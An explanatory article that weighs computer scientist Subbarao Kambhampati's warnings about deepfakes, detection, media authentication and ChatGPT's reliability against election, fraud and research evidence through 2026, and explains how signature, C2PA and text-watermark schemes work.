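# Subbarao Kambhampati on deepfakes, synthetic media and the near-term harms of AI

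## What harms does Kambhampati expect from deepfakes, and have they come?

Subbarao Kambhampati is a professor of computer science at Arizona State University. He studies automated planning, in which a machine works out a sequence of actions to reach a goal, and how people and AI systems can work together. He is a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence and a founding board member of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that studies responsible uses of AI. Since 2017 he has said publicly that AI's present effects on society deserve more attention than a takeover by superintelligent machines. Since 2019 he has also warned about deepfakes.

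A deepfake is an image, voice, video or text that AI has generated or altered and that passes for the real thing, usually a recording of a real person. A program learns the patterns in a large set of examples and then produces new ones with the same patterns, such as the face of a person who doesn't exist or a politician's voice reading a script the politician never saw. Synthetic media is the broader term for everything AI generates or alters this way, whether or not anyone means to deceive.

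In 2019 Kambhampati was also chief AI officer of AI Foundation, a company that had just released Reality Defender 2020, a platform to combat deepfakes in the coming US election. He mentioned the platform in an op-ed that year, and the author's note disclosed his position. A company with such a product gains from public alarm about deepfakes, but he also predicted in the op-ed that AI detectors would eventually stop working, which would not help promote the product.

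### What he counts as a deepfake

Kambhampati defined his terms at a workshop on AI and cybersecurity, where he introduced and moderated a panel. The National Academies' *Deep Fakes* (2019) is the published record. He first distinguished deepfakes from "fake news", which is untrue content, however it was made. A deepfake, by contrast, is defined by how it was made, with a machine generating it by sampling from existing data. Later in the discussion he added that machine-made content "may or may not be objectively true", a possibility that mattered in 2026.

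Kambhampati also distinguished deepfakes, which fool people, from adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool a machine's perception, such as a road sign altered with a few stickers so that a car's vision system misreads it. Nicolas Papernot, then at Google, thought the distinction was less clear, because his team had found in 2018 that adversarial examples affect humans too, even after a short exposure.

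Kambhampati's third term, "deep head fakes", described a harm he raised only as a possibility. Machine-made content could, over time, override a person's whole mental model of reality, whereas one deepfake may leave them with one false belief.

Kambhampati did not regard the technology as bad in itself. Near the end of the session, he remarked that everyone had discussed deepfakes negatively, though they were exciting for virtual reality, games and other entertainment. He also pointed out that demand for those products would fund better generation methods, which forgers would use too.

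### The argument of 2019

Late that year he set out the harms for a general audience in an op-ed in The Hill, *Perception won’t be reality, once AI can manipulate what we see*. He wrote that most recent progress in AI had come in perception. Devices had learned to recognise faces, songs and the gist of an email, and now they could also generate such things. Forgery is as old as history, but forgers had always worked by hand, and AI removes most of the labour. His example was Zao, a Chinese phone app that let anyone put their own face into a famous film scene. He also expected fakes to become harder to spot, and cited the website Which Face Is Real as a sign that most people already could not tell a generated face from a photograph.

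Kambhampati expected harm from deepfakes because they are cheap to make and can be distributed widely. Fake videos could manipulate elections by showing candidates in compromising positions. Spoofed voice and video calls could start a new wave of consumer scams. Anyone's likeness could be used in compromising, sometimes pornographic, pictures.

He wrote that what should frighten people is "not the long term but the short term", the years when most of them still believe what they see. His reasoning is that a fake recording deceives only people who treat recordings as proof. He expects fakes to keep improving but people to stop treating recordings as proof, so the worst period is when fakes are already good and people still trust recordings. In the long run, he thought, neither people nor software would be able to spot a fake, and people would ask for proof of origin instead.

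He didn't say when the short term would end, which makes the forecast hard to refute. An Arizona State University article on his election warnings repeated his sentence about the short term word for word in early 2024, more than four years later, so the vulnerable period had apparently not ended.

One of his own examples also fits the argument poorly. The op-ed opens with several cases, including the viral video that made Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, appear drunk. Its maker slowed down real footage without using AI, and the video still spread to millions of people.

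### Elections

The Pelosi video suggests a weakness in the argument about elections. Cheaper forgery changes politics only if cost had been holding forgers back. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, think it had not. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they examined every case in the magazine WIRED's database of AI use in the 2024 elections worldwide. They judged whether each maker meant to deceive and, for the deceptive cases, estimated what it would have cost to make something similar without AI.

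In 39 of the 78 cases, they found no intent to deceive. For instance, a Californian candidate with laryngitis used a clone of his own voice to read typed messages to voters, and journalists in Venezuela put AI avatars on screen to avoid government retribution. In the other 39, an actor, a video editor or a Photoshop expert could have made similar content for a few hundred dollars at most. The News Literacy Project, which documented misinformation about the 2024 US election, found "cheap fakes" (made without AI, such as slowed footage and misleading cuts) seven times as often as AI-generated content. In Bangladesh, the ratio was above twenty to one.

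Kapoor and Narayanan attribute this to demand. People seek out and share claims that fit what they already believe, without inspecting them closely. A more polished forgery adds little for that audience and does little to convince people who disagree. AI also doesn't make distribution easier, and distribution is the harder part of an influence campaign.

This is a persuasive account of 2024, but the two authors concede that the database may be missing many cases, and they sorted the cases by intent and cost without measuring their effect on voters. A political party can also afford a few hundred dollars much more easily than a teenager can, and Kambhampati's point about Zao was that lay users could now make deepfakes. Still, he listed elections first among the harms he expected, and the first big test went against his prediction.

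The second test came with the US midterms of November 2026, when campaigns were using the tools themselves. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, had found less than $50,000 of spending on AI-generated ads in the whole 2024 cycle. In May 2026 it counted 33 such ads and about $20 million in spending. Its *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) counted 164 ads by early September. Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026) put the count at 220 ads and $137 million by 11 October. After the vote, Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026) reported a final figure from the journalism institute Poynter of $187 million, more than 3,000 times the 2024 sum, with 90 percent of the ads coming from Republican-affiliated groups. The sum is more informative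 than the multiple, because spending in 2024 was almost zero.

These totals cover AI-generated ads of all kinds, not just deepfakes. The project's staff look for ads that carry an AI disclaimer, ads that the press or an ad-tracking firm has reported as AI-made, and ads whose visuals look generated to the project's coders. Even a synthetic handshake used in place of stock footage counts. The figure therefore includes ads that aren't deceptive, but it still undercounts AI use, much of which leaves no visible trace. Greenwood (2026), in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*, noted that only 27 percent of the October ads carried a disclaimer and that 30 states require one in some form.

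Some of the ads were deepfakes by anyone's definition. The best-known came from the Texas Senate race. In June, *How James Talarico's opponents use AI to boost false claims* (Tuquero, 2026) described several AI-generated attack ads that a conservative non-profit had released against James Talarico, the Democratic candidate. His Republican opponent, Ken Paxton, then ran an ad in which a synthetic Talarico writes in a Bible with a crayon and delivers a monologue on God and gender. Rogelberg calls the monologue fabricated, but according to Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026), the script recombined things Talarico had really said, altered some of the wording and dropped some of the context. Kambhampati had allowed for this case at the workshop, a machine-made recording whose content is partly true. Such a recording is hard for fact-checkers to label because neither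 "real" nor "false" describes it.

Talarico won, and Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reported on Republican strategists reviewing losses up and down the ballot. An election result can't isolate the effect of one kind of ad, and Talarico might have won by more without the AI-generated ads. The ads may even have hurt their sponsors. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Axios before the vote that Paxton risked associating himself with a broad public backlash against AI.

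Kambhampati was right that people would make videos putting candidates in compromising positions, but nobody has shown that such videos decided a race. The 2026 spending also fits Kapoor and Narayanan's argument rather well, because the $187 million went on promotion, and getting voters to see the fakes was still expensive even after making them had become cheap.

### Fraud

Kapoor and Narayanan excluded scams, which made up four of the 78 cases, from their argument, reasoning that a more sophisticated video might well be more convincing there. An accountant who is about to transfer money has good reason to look closely, whereas a partisan shares a clumsy fake because he likes the message. Slowed-down footage is also no use to an impostor who has to hold a live conversation in someone else's voice. AI removes that obstacle, which a few hundred dollars would not have done.

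Kambhampati's op-ed opened with such a case. In March 2019, thieves imitated the voice of a German executive and took a quarter of a million dollars from the head of an energy company, who believed he was talking to his boss. ASU News' *ASU researchers discuss the implications of deepfakes*, from June 2024, describes a theft a hundred times larger, in which a finance worker paid $25 million after a live video call with a criminal who appeared on screen as a company executive.

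Those cases are anecdotes, and the first official count came in 2026, when the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center gave AI its own section in its annual report. For 2025, the center logged 22,364 complaints that referred to AI, with losses of $893 million. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) puts losses from all internet crime at $20.877 billion, across more than a million complaints. AI figured in roughly 2 percent of complaints and 4 percent of losses. The average loss per AI-related complaint was about $40,000, about twice the average for all complaints.

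Most of the AI losses, $632 million, came from investment scams, where victims lose large sums with or without AI, so that gap doesn't show that AI makes a given scam twice as profitable. The category also covers more than deepfakes. According to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time*, it includes fake social media profiles and identity documents as well as cloned voices and bogus videos.

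The count could also err in the other direction, since it depends on victims noticing that AI was used. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports the FBI's own caution that the figures may be too low. It also infers that most victims never recognise the technology, because AI accounts for only $632 million of the $8.6 billion in investment fraud. That inference is a stretch, since the share would also be small if most investment fraudsters didn't need AI. The figures probably are too low, though, because a person who has heard a perfect clone of a relative's voice has no reason to report that AI was involved.

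This prediction has held up better than his others, but AI has not displaced older methods of fraud. According to the FBI, business email compromise, in which a criminal poses by email as an executive or a supplier, cost victims $3 billion in 2025, more than three times the total losses in the FBI's AI category.

### Intimate images

The word "deepfake" comes from a Reddit username. Jay Stokes, a Microsoft researcher on Kambhampati's 2019 panel, told the workshop that the user had uploaded many pornographic videos with celebrities' faces inserted. Private people were also early targets. Stokes described how somebody had turned an Australian woman's Facebook photos into lewd fakes and spread them with her personal details. She had no real legal recourse, and when some internet services removed the material at her request, the harassment got worse.

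Kambhampati gave non-consensual images one sentence in his op-ed, under privacy. They deserved more, because the objections that weaken his case on elections don't apply to them. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves list non-consensual images and child sexual abuse material among the real dangers of AI. People could always use image editors to paste a face onto a body, but this took skill and time, which someone with a grudge usually lacked. AI has reduced the labour involved, with the effect Kambhampati predicted.

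A fake nude can harm its victim even if no one believes it is real, so it does not fit Kambhampati's expectation that harm will shrink as people stop believing what they see. People who knew that AI-generated nudes of teenagers were fake still felt negatively about the victims, according to a Wall Street Journal article cited by ASU News.

Legislators have targeted the tools instead. In December 2026 the European Commission announced that an EU-wide ban on AI "nudification" apps, which produce fake nudes from ordinary photographs, had taken effect.

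### Have people grown immune?

"As deep fakes increase in sophistication, so will our immunity to them," Kambhampati wrote in 2019. By immunity he meant that people would put less weight on recordings. He expected them to get worse at spotting fakes, and eventually to fail altogether. In the 2024 ASU News article, he compared this change to people's gradual acceptance of burglar alarms, which would have seemed ridiculous in a 1940s house.

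Pessimism about people's ability to spot fakes looks justified. Delip Rao, AI Foundation's vice president of research, told the 2019 workshop that people are especially bad at detecting fake faces and find fake voices even harder to detect, and the generators have improved a great deal since. *Scripps News poll* (Rafferty, October 2026) reported that 43 percent of voters said AI ads had fooled them during the campaign. Because this figure is self-reported, it leaves out voters who were fooled and never found out. It is also mixed evidence for Kambhampati's view, since voters who say they were fooled were vulnerable at the time but have since learned that a video can be fake.

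Awareness of deepfakes has spread. In a 2023 Pew survey that ASU News cites, 42 percent of Americans could recognise what a deepfake was. Greenwood reports a poll taken three years later for the American Association of Political Consultants' foundation, in which 95 percent of likely voters said it is unacceptable to make an AI video of an opponent saying something he never said. People who hold that opinion know that such videos exist, but they may not remember it while scrolling. A laboratory test of how well they tell real clips from fake ones wouldn't settle whether Kambhampati's forecast has come true, because the forecast is about what they do when they cannot tell.

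The bigger problem is that the immunity Kambhampati expected depends on two changes that may not happen together. People would stop trusting their senses, and they would start insisting on authentication, some check that a recording comes from its claimed source. If only the first happens, genuine recordings become less convincing too. Stokes had warned in 2019 that someone caught in an incriminating photograph could claim it was a fake. In September 2026 Nate Persily of Stanford told Axios that this, rather than people being duped, is the main harm. Tyler Moore of the University of Tulsa had objected at the workshop that trusting nothing may harm society more than the occasional deepfake does.

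There are signs of that harm. A commentator on the 2024 elections told NPR (2024) that AI had polluted the information supply until "people just started to give up". Travis Ridout, co-director of the Wesleyan Media Project, sees voters in 2026 similarly tempted to believe nothing, which makes it hard to vote based on facts. Kreps adds that constant vigilance is tiring, and that tired people may assume a thing is fake until somebody proves otherwise. That assumption is close to the habit Kambhampati hoped for, but there is no easy way for anyone to prove that something is real.

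Some people will also never want proof of what is real. Michael Barlev, a psychologist at Arizona State, argues that people sometimes spread a deepfake because it shows loyalty to their group or disparages a rival, and that they hardly care how realistic it is. Kambhampati accepts this point, and told ASU News that "computer science can't help you" if you choose to believe in unreal things.

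## Why does he expect detection to fail, and what would authentication do instead?

In 2019 Kambhampati wrote in The Hill that AI could help catch deepfakes by exploiting known weaknesses in the AI that makes them, and he listed techniques that already did this. But he expected those weaknesses to disappear and the detectors to stop working as a result. Until then, he thought AI could be "an effective part of the solution".

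He expects detection to fail because developers train a detector to pick up some measurable difference between real and fake examples, and forgers can look for the same difference and remove it. According to the National Academies record, Jay Stokes gave the example of blinking at the 2019 workshop. A 2018 paper had pointed out that people in deepfake videos rarely blink, and Stokes expected forgers to fix this now that they knew. In the long run the forger has the advantage, because if a generator ever reproduces the statistical patterns of real recordings exactly, no difference is left to find and a detector can only guess.

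### The clues and how well they work

Kambhampati mentioned two clues that a still image is fake, flaws in the pixels that people don't notice and backgrounds that don't make sense. Most generators in 2019 had trouble with backgrounds. He compared their pictures to dreams, in which the faces are often fine and the story around them is odd. For videos of people, detectors checked whether lip movements, speech patterns and gestures went together as they do in the real speaker.

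The match between lips and speech is still an excellent clue in the laboratory. The detector in *AuViRe* (2025), which relies on this match, scored 99.8 on one academic collection of fakes but 75.5 on videos from social media. The score is the "area under the curve", or AUC, the probability, in percent, that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine file. Guessing scores 50.

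Other detectors do poorly outside the laboratory too. In *Fit for Purpose?*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested a range of them on 232 images and 173 videos from a database of political deepfakes that had circulated on social media since 2018. No academic or government detector reached an AUC of 75 on either. Commercial tools did better on images. Reality Defender, which shares its name with the platform that Kambhampati's company released in 2019, judged 93.5 percent of them correctly. On video, the best of three commercial tools was right 77 percent of the time. Calling every video fake would have been right 81.5 percent of the time, because that share of the videos was fake.

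Kambhampati expected detectors to fail because fakes would no longer have flaws. The detectors in these tests seem to have failed instead because the files differed from the ones they were trained on. Social media platforms shrink and compress what people upload, and compression leaves traces in the files. Delip Rao told the 2019 workshop that these traces tended to make his team's model mistake compressed images for fakes. *AUDDT* (2025) describes a similar problem with sound, where a detector marked 82 percent of real voice recordings as fake after software had enhanced them.

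Better training can recover some of the lost accuracy. On images that circulated in 2024, the best commercial detector had reached 82 percent accuracy, and three open-source ones had scored between 61 and 69 percent. Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025), in *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, raised one of those open-source methods to 81 percent by tuning its training settings, so the images still contained clues that the earlier version had missed.

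*VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, July 2026) compared 36 detectors on 100 deliberately difficult images. The best detector caught 99 percent of the fakes, while two thirds of the detectors caught fewer than half. Detection could still work by then, but how well it worked depended heavily on which tool a person used.

### False alarms

The strongest detector in *VendorBench-100* also wrongly flagged three of the 21 genuine images as fake. Kambhampati had raised the problem of such false positives in 2019, when a workshop participant imagined a deepfake that pushes a military commander into a disastrous decision. Fast detection would be crucial there, but Kambhampati said false positives get in the way. Rao agreed and added that they make people stop trusting the tool.

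False alarms can quickly outnumber correct detections, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a platform receives 1,000,000 videos, 1 percent of which are fake, and its detector catches 95 percent of the fakes but wrongly flags 5 percent of the real videos. The detector would flag 9,500 fakes and 49,500 real videos.

| | Videos | Flagged as fake |
|---|---|---|
| Fake | 10,000 | 9,500 |
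| Real | 990,000 | 49,500 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 59,000 |

Only 9,500 of the 59,000 flagged videos, about 16 percent, are fake. The detector rarely mislabels a video, but real videos outnumber fakes 99 to 1. For even half of its flags to be right, it would have to flag fewer than 1 percent of real videos.

The same detector is much more reliable for a fact-checker who receives as many fakes as real videos, because 95 percent of its flags are then right. Detection therefore suits someone who already has a reason to doubt a particular clip. Kambhampati thought the military might cope, because several people would examine an important recording and check it against other sources, but a platform can't do that for 59,000 videos.

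Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) argue in the Microsoft study *Media Integrity and Authentication* that better detectors will create a further difficulty, because people will rely on them more and the fakes that still get through will do more damage.

### How a signature works

For the authentication he wants people to insist on, Kambhampati suggested cryptographic methods of establishing a recording's provenance, meaning its origin and history. At the workshop he described one of them, a digital signature on all media to show that it came from a trusted source. He didn't go into the mechanics, but the usual method has four steps:

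1. The camera computes a hash of the file, a short string of characters that depends on every bit in it. Changing a single pixel produces a different hash.
2. The camera signs the hash with a secret key and attaches the signature to the file.
3. The viewer's software computes the hash again from the file it received. It then uses the camera's public key, which anyone may have, to check the signature against that hash.
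4. If they match, the file is the one the camera signed. Any edit since then breaks the match.

Nobody can feasibly work out a secret key from its public key, so a forger has to steal the secret key or misuse the device that holds it.

The leading standard for signing media is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which Microsoft co-founded in 2021. Under C2PA, a file carries a signed record, called a manifest, of its origin and later changes. Even a legitimate crop means a photo no longer matches the camera's signature, so the editing software signs a new manifest that lists the crop. A certificate identifies the owner of each signing key, and the viewer's software checks whether the signer is on a list of trusted signers.

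A valid signature proves that a particular key signed that exact file. It can't show that the scene was genuine, because people can stage an event for a signing camera or point the camera at a screen playing a deepfake. Developers raised the problem of filming a screen about Reference Image, a mode on Apple's iPhone 18 Pro that signs the pixel data at the sensor, according to InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026). A missing signature proves even less, since many honest people use cameras that don't sign files.

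### A relative on the phone

When a relative calls in distress and asks for money, there is no signed file to check. Kambhampati discussed this case separately, writing that asking loved ones on the phone to authenticate themselves may offend our sense of trust, but that we may have to accept this as AI improves.

He didn't say how they should do it. A family could agree on a code word, or hang up and call back on a number they already know. At the workshop, Wenke Lee of the Georgia Institute of Technology suggested random biometric challenges, which an impostor would struggle to answer convincingly. Lee wondered whether these might be a better use of effort than detecting fakes.

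Code words and callbacks are probably the most practical part of Kambhampati's advice. Two people can agree on a code word without waiting for camera makers or a standards body, and a company can require a callback before any large payment. Both also protect against voice-cloning fraud, the harm he predicted best.

### Attacks on signatures

Signing recordings takes far more cooperation. Stokes told the workshop that if someone steals a certificate, its owner has to revoke it on every camera and issue a new one, which he called costly and brittle at the scale of the internet. Young and colleagues add that a forger may not need to steal a certificate, because the owner of an ordinary computer can alter any program on it, including the one that writes the manifest, and so get a valid signature on a false statement. Phones protect their signing software better. C2PA now issues certificates that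 state how secure the signing device is, but platforms have not decided how to show this to viewers.

Removing a signature is much easier than forging one. A screenshot doesn't include the manifest, and some platforms strip it from uploads. Young and colleagues propose hiding in the image a watermark that points to a stored copy of the manifest. As a last resort, they would use a fingerprint, a looser kind of hash that survives small edits. Fingerprints could also support the global databases of known fakes that Kambhampati proposed in 2019, though the Microsoft team thinks fingerprints produce too many wrong matches for the public to rely on.

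The team examined 60 combinations of results that a checker could get from using all three methods together, and only 20 justified a confident verdict. The team also expects sophisticated attackers, such as governments, to be able to defeat all three methods.

Some attacks use the authentication system to discredit real photos. In Microsoft's *A new study explores how AI shapes what you can trust online*, Jessica Young describes a real photo of a stadium where 80 percent of the crowd is cheering for the home team. A rival who wants to call the crowd fake uses an AI tool to slightly alter one person in the corner. The tool correctly records that AI edited the picture, and a crude checker then labels it AI-generated. The study's remedy is to show viewers which part changed, next to a small copy of the original.

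A forger can also do the reverse, by stripping the identifying marks from an AI-generated picture and signing it again with a stolen camera certificate. The checker then accepts it as a photograph until somebody reports the theft. Microsoft has promoted C2PA from the start, so its researchers had little reason to exaggerate these weaknesses.

Signatures can also expose the people who use them. In an August 2026 post on the site Techdirt, Mike Masnick retells a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS in which a documentary filmmaker wants to pass footage of corporate wrongdoing to reporters anonymously. Her editing software, which supports C2PA, asked for her name and email address when she installed it, and WITNESS worries that the data attached to the footage could identify her.

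### How many people use it

Google, Nikon, Leica and Canon sell devices that can sign pictures under the C2PA standard. TikTok joined C2PA's steering committee in July 2026, according to The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026). Apple used its own design for Reference Image instead of the C2PA standard, so viewers may need more than one kind of checker.

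Legislation may speed this up. According to Young and colleagues, California's AI Transparency Act will require large platforms to detect provenance data and show it to users from January 2027, and will require makers of cameras and phones for the Californian market to offer it from 2028.

But in January 2026, the same researchers still expected that a checker would find nothing to confirm in most files. This is a serious problem for Kambhampati's plan, because anyone who insisted on authentication today would have to reject nearly all genuine recordings along with the fakes. It would most hurt people who film abuses with whatever phone they have.

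### Law, labels and education

Kambhampati told the workshop that a government can legislate against deepfakes but that this won't stop bad actors from making them. When Tyler Moore argued that lawmakers could target intent, as they do with people who impersonate police officers, Kambhampati agreed that such laws can help but doubted they would ever be a global solution at the scale of the internet.

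He also overstated what California's Assembly Bill 730 did, writing in the op-ed that it had made deepfake videos illegal and gave individuals some privacy protection. AB 730 was an election law that barred people from maliciously distributing deceptive audio or video of a candidate within 60 days of an election, unless it was labeled as manipulated. The privacy protection came from a companion bill, AB 602, which let people sue over sexually explicit deepfakes of themselves.

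Free speech also limits such laws. *Synthetic Media Policy* (Goodman, Williams and Hendrix, 2025) describes how a federal court ruled against a California law on election deepfakes, partly because compulsory labels would burden parody.

Hany Farid, who studies digital forensics at the University of California, Berkeley, is more hopeful about the law. He told Scientific American that governments should rewrite liability rules and go after the choke points that make digital deception cheap and profitable. This partly answers Kambhampati, because a law that reaches the companies forgers depend on doesn't need to reach every forger. Such a law would do less about people who run freely available models on their own computers.

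He also had little faith in labels because of those people. Some experts had proposed that AI systems should identify themselves as AI and label everything they generate, but he objected that this relies on goodwill all over the world. Several governments have since made labels compulsory, but Young and colleagues still expect malicious content from open-source models to carry none. Labelling only some content can even mislead readers. Goodman and colleagues cite research on fact-checking labels suggesting that readers start to assume unlabelled claims are accurate.

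By 2024 he was putting education first. "The biggest solution … is education," he said in an Arizona State University article, and he wanted people to understand that "the days of trusting your ears and eyes are over". He also recommended tabletop exercises, in which officials rehearse a crisis before it happens. In 2019 he had given public education a smaller role, alongside policy and ahead of the long-term move to authentication. Education is quicker to provide than a signature on every camera, but while it teaches people what to doubt, it doesn't give them a way to confirm what is true.

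### The cost of doubt

Moore's warning about the harm of trusting nothing was not aimed at Kambhampati. Yevgeniy Vorobeychik of Washington University in St. Louis had asked whether society might be healthier if everyone agreed that digital content is untrustworthy, and Rao had doubted that people could live that way. Kambhampati wants people to trust authenticated recordings. But because so few recordings carry a signature, the two positions lead to much the same behaviour for now.

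People with something to hide would benefit most, because they could dismiss genuine evidence as fake, as Stokes had warned. In 2019 the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this the liar's dividend. Goodman and colleagues report that some experts think scepticism is already the default, but the evidence they mention is anecdotal.

*The Liar's Dividend* (2025), by Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno, measured the effect in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned of real political scandals and then read a made-up response from the politician. Politicians who falsely called the story misinformation kept more support than those who apologised or stayed silent. This worked mainly when the scandal was presented in a written report, and largely failed when it was shown on video.

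That is reassuring for now, but it is a problem for Kambhampati's advice. The excuse failed because people still believed what they saw on video, a habit he wants them to give up. If they give it up before signatures are common, politicians may be able to deny video as easily as text. Young and colleagues consider a signature on the original file the only trustworthy defence against such a denial, but a bystander who films a scandal will have one only if their phone signed the video at the time.

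## What does he think language models do to our sense of truth?

Signing works even less well for writing than for photographs, because anyone can copy out a paragraph without its signature. Kambhampati turned to writing in early 2023, in a second op-ed for The Hill, *Beauty, lies & ChatGPT*. OpenAI had released the chatbot ChatGPT two months earlier, and some school districts had already banned it for fear that students would use it to write essays. Kambhampati thought the problem went beyond essays, because people had always treated good writing as a sign of good content, and a machine could now write well about anything, true or not.

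### Why he calls ChatGPT "afactual"

ChatGPT runs on a large language model (LLM), a program that learns from huge amounts of text to predict the next word. In an example from The New York Times' *When A.I. Chatbots Hallucinate* (2023), the model might follow "The New York Times is a" with "newspaper". It adds that word to the text, predicts the next one, and repeats this until the answer is complete. The 2023 version could process about 3,000 words of conversation at once. Kambhampati thought this capacity and the model's size explained why its paragraphs were so coherent.

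An LLM learns patterns among words and keeps no index of the documents it learned them from, so it can't look up an answer and instead puts together a plausible one. Kambhampati contrasted this reconstruction with a search engine's retrieval of pages that people wrote. He wrote that ChatGPT has no concept of truth or falsity. It is neither telling the truth nor lying, which would require knowing the truth and hiding it, and he called it "afactual". He conceded that human memory is also a reconstruction, which is why eyewitnesses can be unreliable, but people can sometimes check their memories against an outside source.

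The New York Times, for example, asked ChatGPT when the paper had first reported on artificial intelligence. ChatGPT gave a date in July 1956, a headline, and a summary of an article about a conference at Dartmouth College. Everything in the answer was plausible for a newspaper of 1956, and the conference did happen, but the article never existed. The paper didn't print the phrase "artificial intelligence" until 1963.

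"Afactual" describes next-word prediction on its own well, but it was already an incomplete description of ChatGPT, because OpenAI also had human testers rate answers for truth and usefulness and trained the system on the ratings. Later evidence also counts against the description. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) told chatbots to argue for conspiracy theories and allowed them to lie. The chatbots became far less effective at promoting the theories when the researchers added an instruction to give only accurate information, which is hard to explain if nothing in the model separates true statements from false ones. Kambhampati's more modest claim, that nobody can guarantee the accuracy of a given answer, doesn't depend on whether the models are afactual.

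### Chatbots as search engines

After Microsoft put an LLM into its search engine, Bing, people asked whether anyone would still need Google. Kambhampati objected that generally accurate answers aren't good enough for search, because people mostly search for things they don't know and so can't pick out the wrong answers. He feared that Google and Bing would become "authoritative fountains of misinformation". In May 2023 he told The New York Times that he wouldn't ask a chatbot a question unless he already knew the answer.

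His op-ed was less strict. He allowed that an LLM could interpret the user's question, call a search engine and summarise the results, which would reduce the errors and still feel like a conversation. Microsoft and Google were already doing something like this. Bing ran a web search and added the results to the user's question before passing it to the LLM. Yet when The New York Times put its question about the first AI article to Bing, the chatbot also cited an article that didn't exist, with a realistic web address.

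Many chatbots now use this remedy, searching the web and linking to their sources. This changes one important part of his 2023 description, since a user can open the link and read what a person wrote. But the model still composes its summary word by word, so it can introduce an error even when the search succeeds. In May 2026 the programmer Simon Willison quoted a New York Times editors' note about such a mistake. An AI tool had summarised the views of the Canadian politician Pierre Poilievre and presented the summary as a quotation, and a reporter had printed it as his words.

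More capable models haven't always been more accurate. The New York Times' *A.I. Is Getting More Powerful, but Its Hallucinations Are Getting Worse* reported error rates as high as 79 percent on one test of the "reasoning" systems of 2025, which work through a problem in steps before answering. A defender of those systems told Axios that they make more errors because they make more attempts (*Why AI is still making things up*, 2025).

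Those models are old, and their error rates are a poor guide to today's chatbots that search the web. But Kambhampati's objection to "generally" accurate answers still holds as long as some errors remain, since a user who doesn't know the answer can't spot them without opening the links. Improvement may make the remaining errors more harmful. OpenAI warned in a paper, which The New York Times cited in 2023, that users trust a model more as it becomes more truthful, so they check it less. For a chatbot that links to its sources, a more useful rule than his would be to ask only questions whose answers one is willing to check.

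### Good form and true content

Kambhampati's main claim in the op-ed was that language models make readers' habit of judging content by form "all but untenable". People have always relied on such shortcuts, he wrote, taking beauty for character and good writing for truth. They knew these were imperfect guides but kept them because they save work. A teacher who grades an essay on its grammar and five-paragraph structure can skip the harder job of judging whether the argument is original. News readers can assume that a well-written story is probably true. Once anybody can produce good prose without effort, its quality is almost no evidence of the thought or care behind it.

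He added that a badly expressed original idea might become the best sign that a human wrote something. This works only if the reader judges the idea, because an LLM can write clumsily on request. Teachers then have to assess originality again, which they could avoid when they relied on good form.

Kambhampati thought it might be "not an entirely bad thing" if LLMs forced people to stop judging content by its form. In the abstract for *Beauty, Lies and ChatGPT*, a talk he gave at Arizona State that April, he wrote that people without literary or artistic talent would be able to create rich imaginary worlds, but that society's ability to judge truth, provenance and ownership would suffer.

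### Detecting machine-written text

Schools hoped that software for detecting AI text would let them avoid the change. Kambhampati called these detection attempts "frantic" and expected them only to postpone the inevitable. As with deepfakes, the early tools raised many false alarms, and OpenAI's own detector had classified original Shakespeare as AI-generated.

He thought one idea more robust, a "white list" of words that the model would favour as it wrote. Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, had just published a method of this kind. Before the model picks each word, a program uses the preceding word to divide the vocabulary at random into two halves, green and red. The division changes from word to word, but anyone with the program's secret key can reproduce it later. (Strictly, the method works on tokens, which may be parts of words.)

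*Authorship and the Politics and Ethics of LLM Watermarks* (2024) describes the simplest version, in which the model may choose only green words. This damages the text where only one word fits. Every's *Claude's Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026) gives the example "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called", where the next word is almost certainly "Principia". If that word is red, the model has to write something false. A softer version only makes green words somewhat more likely. The model still chooses "Principia", but where several words would fit, it tends to pick a green one. Kambhampati's white list corresponds to the green half.

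To check a text, a program with the key counts the green words. In ordinary writing each word has an even chance of being green, so 200 words should contain about 100, with a standard deviation of √(200 × ½ × ½) = √50, or about 7. Suppose the program counts 130. The score, called z, is the number of standard deviations above the expected count:

z = (130 − 100) / √50 ≈ 4.2

Ordinary text would score that high by chance less than once in 50,000 tries, so the test can raise far fewer false alarms than a detector that has no planted signal to look for.

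It needs enough text, however. If 13 words out of 20 are green, the proportion is the same, but z is only 1.3, and ordinary text scores at least that high about one time in eight. Predictable text, such as a list of dates or a standard legal clause, also carries little signal because the model has few words to choose from. Editing does the most damage because each word determines the colours for the next one, so replacing a word disturbs two checks. Replacing every second word at random would bring the whole count back to chance.

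Kambhampati doubted that companies would adopt such a scheme, especially if they sold writing assistance. Google adopted one fairly soon, and according to Every it has watermarked text from its Gemini models since 2024. Anthropic followed in August 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide* linked the decision to European Union transparency rules that took effect that month. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg also reads it as compliance with the law, and says roughly 190 companies have committed to the same framework, though they may not all be marking their text yet. Anthropic has also been adding the watermark to older models, but warns that it may be unreliable on six of them if a developer changes the settings that control how the model picks words.

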